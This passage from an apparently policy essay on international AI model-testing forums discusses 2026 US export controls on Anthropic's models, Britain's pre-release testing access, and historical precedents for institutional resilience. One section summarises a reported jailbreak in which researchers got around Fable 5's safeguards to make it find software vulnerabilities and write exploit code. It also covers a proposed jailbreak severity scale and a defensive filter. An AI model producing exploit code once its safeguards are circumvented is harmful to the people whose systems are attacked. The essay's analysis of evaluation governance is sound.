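| Like-minded group, such as the Network | Yes | Yes, in three joint exercises | Probably, though one exercise left out the models' names | No, China is outside |
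| US-China talks | Sometimes, depending on wider relations | None announced | Untested, with no results to publish | Yes |
| Unofficial meetings | Yes, if hosts and funders stay interested | Rarely, though some could | Governments have no formal veto | Scientists do, but not as representatives |
| Universal consensus forum | Usually, sometimes after days of argument | Mostly reviews of existing research | No, if governments must approve the text | Usually |

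The Network does best on testing, but partly because its members left out the most difficult participant and avoided some of the most difficult subjects. The US-China talks involve the right governments but include very little technical work. Unofficial meetings have produced more substance than the official dialogue, at least in public, but they cannot give an evaluator access to a closed model.

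These forums could pass work to one another. CAISI belongs to the Network and would be an obvious choice to staff the American side of a testing exchange with China. It could ask a Chinese institute to test an open-weight model using the Network's public manual on automated evaluation. Each side would publish its scores and logs, and an institute in Singapore could repeat the test if they disagreed. A Norwegian seismic station did something similar for the United States and the Soviet Union in 1988.

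This would only require China and the United States to let their evaluators publish the results. China would not have to join the Network, and the United States would not have to share a closed model.

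## What can no rule of procedure prevent?

Tests of closed models, unlike tests of open-weight models, depend on access that a government can withdraw without going through the forum. In 2026 the United States restricted access to American models twice. The second restriction applied to Britain, a close ally and the Network's coordinator.

### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved organisations, for finding weaknesses in computer systems before attackers did. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords that the country's AI Security Institute was one of a handful of organisations that had used both versions before release.

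On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

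The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. They had made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work and reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same code.

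Anthropic had strong reasons to want that result, but outside evaluators could have checked it, because other companies' customers could already use several of the models in the comparison. The government did not have to wait for such a check. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export controls bureau, told a congressional committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision or was required to (S&P Global, 2026).

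Anthropic also complained that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, so governments had no agreed threshold for acting. It proposed a score based on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A testing forum would be a natural place to develop such a scale. Governments would not have to follow it, but officials who acted on a low-scoring jailbreak would at least have to explain why.

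Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models four days later. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reason was Anthropic's promise to look for security risks and fix them.

Testing continued during those eighteen days, but the new tests Anthropic described were done with the US government. Anthropic trained a filter that the company says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic also offered the US government earlier access to future models.

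Foreign users fared worse. About 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had received access to Mythos 5 for work on systems such as power, water and health care, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* ("Europe needs American AI, and that is precisely the problem"). When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its international partners.

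A South Korean official told MLex in July that the American moves had caused unease among the leading national institutes. The Network still met in Seoul that month and completed its manual on automated evaluation, work that did not require Mythos.

### Trusted partners

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days after the order. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give foreign countries or companies access to advanced American models, mainly to improve their cyber defences. President Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that American and European financial systems are connected, so both sides gain if Europeans can use the best models safely (The National, *G7 pitches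 trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026).

The summit ended without an agreement on the scheme, as Clubic reported. Even a successful scheme might have done little for evaluators, because its supporters were thinking mostly of users. A bank that wants to patch its software can wait a month for a new model, but an institute that wants to find a flaw before release may not be able to wait.

Washington had also already used the phrase "trusted partners", in a less generous sense. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the US government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

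### Britain loses its early look

Anthropic released its next version, Mythos 5.1, only to American organisations. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

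There is a defensible case for letting American testers go first, because if a model can find unknown flaws in American government software, each person who gets it before the flaws are repaired adds risk. But Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the British institute had tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. American testers may have had those models first, in which case the September request only formalised the order. In the reported remarks, the official did not identify any harm from the earlier arrangement.

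A 30-day wait would set the British institute back considerably. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 in less than four months, so at least a quarter of Mythos 5's time as the company's newest version would have passed before British testing began. If the company released a model to the public on the day the American review ended, the British institute could not test it before release.

The United States reversed its request less than three weeks after the request became public, according to a *Telegraph* report cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he credited weeks of work with the US government and the companies, including discussions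 at the UN and a gathering that King Charles hosted in Scotland. The arrangement was between two governments, so other members of the Network would presumably have to lobby for themselves.

It is not clear how much access Britain recovered. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list all the models under test, so the institute may or may not have received Mythos 5.1. When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country that depends on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

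The weak point was the British institute's reliance on voluntary agreements with companies, because a company can only promise what its own government allows. An access agreement between governments would be harder to drop quietly, though a government could still break it.

Health officials faced a similar problem in early 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to WHO's laboratories, which needed them to track the virus and prepare vaccines. Indonesian officials objected that companies were using the samples to make vaccines Indonesia could not afford. No WHO rule could force the country to send samples. In May 2011, after four years of negotiation, WHO's members adopted a framework under which countries share samples, and the manufacturers that benefit supply some vaccines or medicines and help pay for the system.

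Britain can also trade its testers' expertise. Its institute spent part of the spring helping Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, and a US government that worries about jailbreaks should want those testers to look early. But Britain's bargaining position is weaker than Indonesia's was, because WHO had no other source of Indonesian viruses, while the United States has its own testing institute.

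### Leaving, with or without paying

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies that he considered contrary to American interests. Thirty-one were part of the UN. The list included the UN climate convention, the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart IPBES, and the United Nations University, which handles administration for staff who support the UN's AI panel. For UN bodies, the order defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding, as far as the law permits.

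The American decision to leave the climate convention and the IPCC is evidence against the theory that a veto keeps a great power in a forum. Both bodies work by consensus, so other governments could not have outvoted the United States in either of them. American complaints about the ILO in the 1970s were at least partly about losing votes. By 2026, however, the administration did not want the climate bodies' work at all, so being able to block their texts gave it little reason to stay.

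Rules about leaving have a mixed record. When Congress approved American membership of WHO in 1948, it required the United States to give a year's notice before withdrawing and to pay its dues for the current financial year. The Trump administration gave notice in January 2025 and withdrew the country a year later, but by WHO's count the United States still owed about $260 million. American officials denied that the country had to pay before leaving.

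The year's notice required for withdrawal was more useful than the rule about dues. In January 2025, American health officials told staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to stop working with WHO. In February, the agency's scientists still took part by video in the WHO meeting that selects strains for the next flu vaccine. The United States was still a member and also needed the vaccine.

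The IPCC's rules also helped American scientists by allowing observer organisations, as well as governments, to nominate authors. The United States sent no delegation to the IPCC's session in Hangzhou in February 2025, and NASA ended its contract for the staff who supported the working group on cutting emissions. But a group of American universities with observer status began to nominate scientists through an alliance hosted by the American Geophysical Union.

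An AI forum could easily copy this rule by letting universities and professional societies nominate evaluators. If a government left, the forum would not automatically lose every expert from that country. Those experts would lack their government's money, computing power and access to closed models, which is a large loss, but they would still know how their institute ran the earlier tests.

A forum can also prepare for the loss of a member's contributions. If one member pays a quarter of the budget, a reserve of three months' spending covers its absence for a year. If members had to give two years' notice of withdrawal, as the ILO's constitution requires, staff would have time to find other funders or wind down projects, provided the departing member kept paying during that period.

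### The empty chair in the Arctic

A government can also keep its membership and stop attending. On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, seven of the Arctic Council's eight members announced a pause in their participation. Russia held the chair, so the other seven would have had to travel to Russia for meetings that it chaired.

The Council's technical work takes place in six working groups, whose experts monitor things like pollution, wildlife and melting ice. In June 2022, the seven members other than Russia restarted projects that did not involve it. Norway took over the chair at an online meeting in May 2023. That August, all eight members agreed on guidelines that let the working groups make decisions in writing, and in February 2024 they agreed that the groups could gradually resume meetings by video.

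The seven governments did not want their officials to be seen meeting Russian officials, but the scientists mainly needed someone to approve their projects. Written procedure, in which officials exchange documents, gave the scientists an answer without a meeting. The Council decides by consensus, so the guidelines and the change of chair both needed Russia's agreement. Russia was not satisfied for long, and in early 2024 it suspended its annual payments until the Council resumed full work with all members.

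Seventeen months passed before the first written decisions. If an AI forum stopped for that long, most of the models on its programme would be obsolete when it resumed. The forum could adopt in advance a procedure for making decisions in writing, which would take effect automatically whenever a set number of members refused to meet, so that members would not have to negotiate one during a war.

Research suffered in ways that written decisions could not repair. In *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change* (2024), Efrén López-Blanco and colleagues compared a network of Arctic research stations with and without its Russian members. Without them, the network represented the region less well, and for some features of Arctic ecosystems the resulting error was about as large as the change that climate models project by the end of the century. Approving a project in writing does not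 give foreign scientists access to a Siberian field site. Nor would a vote in an AI forum give them access to a model such as Mythos.

### When a technical conversation becomes an export

A law at home can forbid experts to talk even when they are willing to meet and their forum welcomes them. On 16 May 2019, the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List, which meant that American companies needed a licence to give it technology covered by US export rules. Huawei was one of the largest contributors to the standards for 5G mobile networks, so its engineers and American engineers regularly met and criticised one another's designs.

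American companies did not know whether explaining a design in such a meeting counted as giving technology to Huawei. Some told their engineers to say less or stay away. The IEEE, a professional association that publishes standards and journals, barred Huawei employees from reviewing journal papers. It lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

US export rules generally do not apply to published information, so a standards meeting open to anyone, with public documents, was legally safer than a private exchange. Peer review had looked risky because the papers were not yet public.

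In June 2020, thirteen months after the listing, the Commerce Department changed the rule so that American companies could share less-sensitive technology with Huawei for the purpose of developing standards. In September 2022 it extended the exception to other companies on the list and to some software. It made these changes because officials and senators feared that if American engineers stayed silent, Huawei would have more influence over the standards that everyone would use.

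Standards bodies could not overrule US export rules, but the harm caused by American participants' silence in their meetings gave Washington a reason to change them. An AI forum would have similar leverage only if its methods mattered commercially, because Washington will not change export rules to save work that companies and regulators ignore.

The order of June 2026 went much further than the Huawei listing because it applied to every foreign national rather than to one Chinese company. Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer on its own staff prompt Fable. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries.

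Testing institutes could reduce this danger by using public benchmarks and publishing their code and logs whenever they safely can. For anything they cannot publish, each institute could get written permission from its government's export office before an exercise starts, listing the files it may send and the people who may see them. The paperwork would be tedious and the government could cancel the permission, but engineers would not have to guess during a conversation whether they are breaking the law.

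### A forum of China's own

In July 2025 China proposed a forum of its own. On 16 July 2026 its foreign minister and representatives of other countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony. The 29 signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela (*Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, The Straits Times), as well as Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*).

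Little is known about how the organisation will work. *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), a release from the Shanghai government's website, describes an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. It is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to follow the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits". The release does not describe a voting rule, a budget or a programme of tests.

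Two earlier organisations that China helped to found make decisions in different ways, and "extensive consultation" could describe either. Their rules therefore do not show how this one will decide. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group, decides by consensus, or by consensus minus one when it suspends or expels a member. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank decides by vote, weighted partly by each member's capital. China has about a quarter of the votes, enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority.

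The choice of voting rule will matter to other members. Brazil or Indonesia could stop a text that served only Chinese companies if the forum required consensus, but they might need allies to do so under a weighted vote.

No rule in the Network could have prevented China from founding this organisation. The usual fear is that each forum will develop its own tests, so a model could pass in Shanghai and fail in London for reasons nobody can identify. Even the three friendly institutes in the Llama pilot got different scores at first.

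The investment bank is a more hopeful precedent. When China proposed it, the United States urged its allies to stay out, but Britain joined in 2015, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. The bank financed many of its early projects jointly with the World Bank, often under the World Bank's environmental and procurement rules. The two could work together because they wanted to build similar things, and the new bank saved effort by using existing rules.

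Chinese evaluators could likewise use the Network's public manual without joining the Network or acknowledging it. If Shanghai's organisation ever tests models and publishes its prompts, settings and logs, outsiders could compare its scores with those of other institutes. Both conditions are uncertain. A country could also belong to both forums and carry methods between them, much as neutral countries did in the seismologists' group.

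### Does procedure only reflect political will?

All of this seems to support the sceptics' view of procedure. John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power among states and have little independent effect on what states do. Britain recovered its access to American models by lobbying. The United States left bodies in which it had a veto, and left WHO without paying its dues. In each case the outcome depended on what one powerful government wanted.

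The Arctic Council fits that view less well. By August 2023, relations between Russia and the other seven members had not improved, and the war continued. Yet the working groups began taking decisions again, with Russia included, once members had a way to decide without meeting. All eight governments probably wanted the Council to survive, but they had wanted that in 2022 as well, and for most of the time in between they had no procedure that let them act on it.

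*After Hegemony* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Keohane, gives the classic account of why this happens. Governments with a shared interest may still fail to cooperate, because they lack information about one another and because every new bargain takes time and effort. Institutions reduce both problems. They are also harder to create than to maintain, so they can outlast the political conditions in which governments founded them. Keohane's argument applies to governments that are undecided, or that want to cooperate this year and did not last year. It does not require rules to restrain a government that is determined to leave.

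Suppose two rivals get along well enough to test models together for 18 months in every five years. If they have to spend a year negotiating a new forum each time, they get six months of testing. With the same political will, they get 15 months if they can restart an old forum in three.

A country that leaves the Paris Agreement can rejoin especially quickly. The United States left on 4 November 2020, and President Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office the following January. Membership resumed 30 days later, so the country was outside for only 107 days. But an easy return also means that a country loses less by leaving. The next president withdrew the United States again, with effect from January 2026.

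An AI forum would have to preserve its technical work as well as keep a seat open for an absent member, because staff forget things and software stops working. At least two institutes in different countries could store the prompts, code, settings and logs from every joint exercise, along with the names of the engineers who ran the tests. If the American institute left, the other nine members would need a copy of its version of Cybench to repeat the hacking tests that used it and compare newer models with the old scores.
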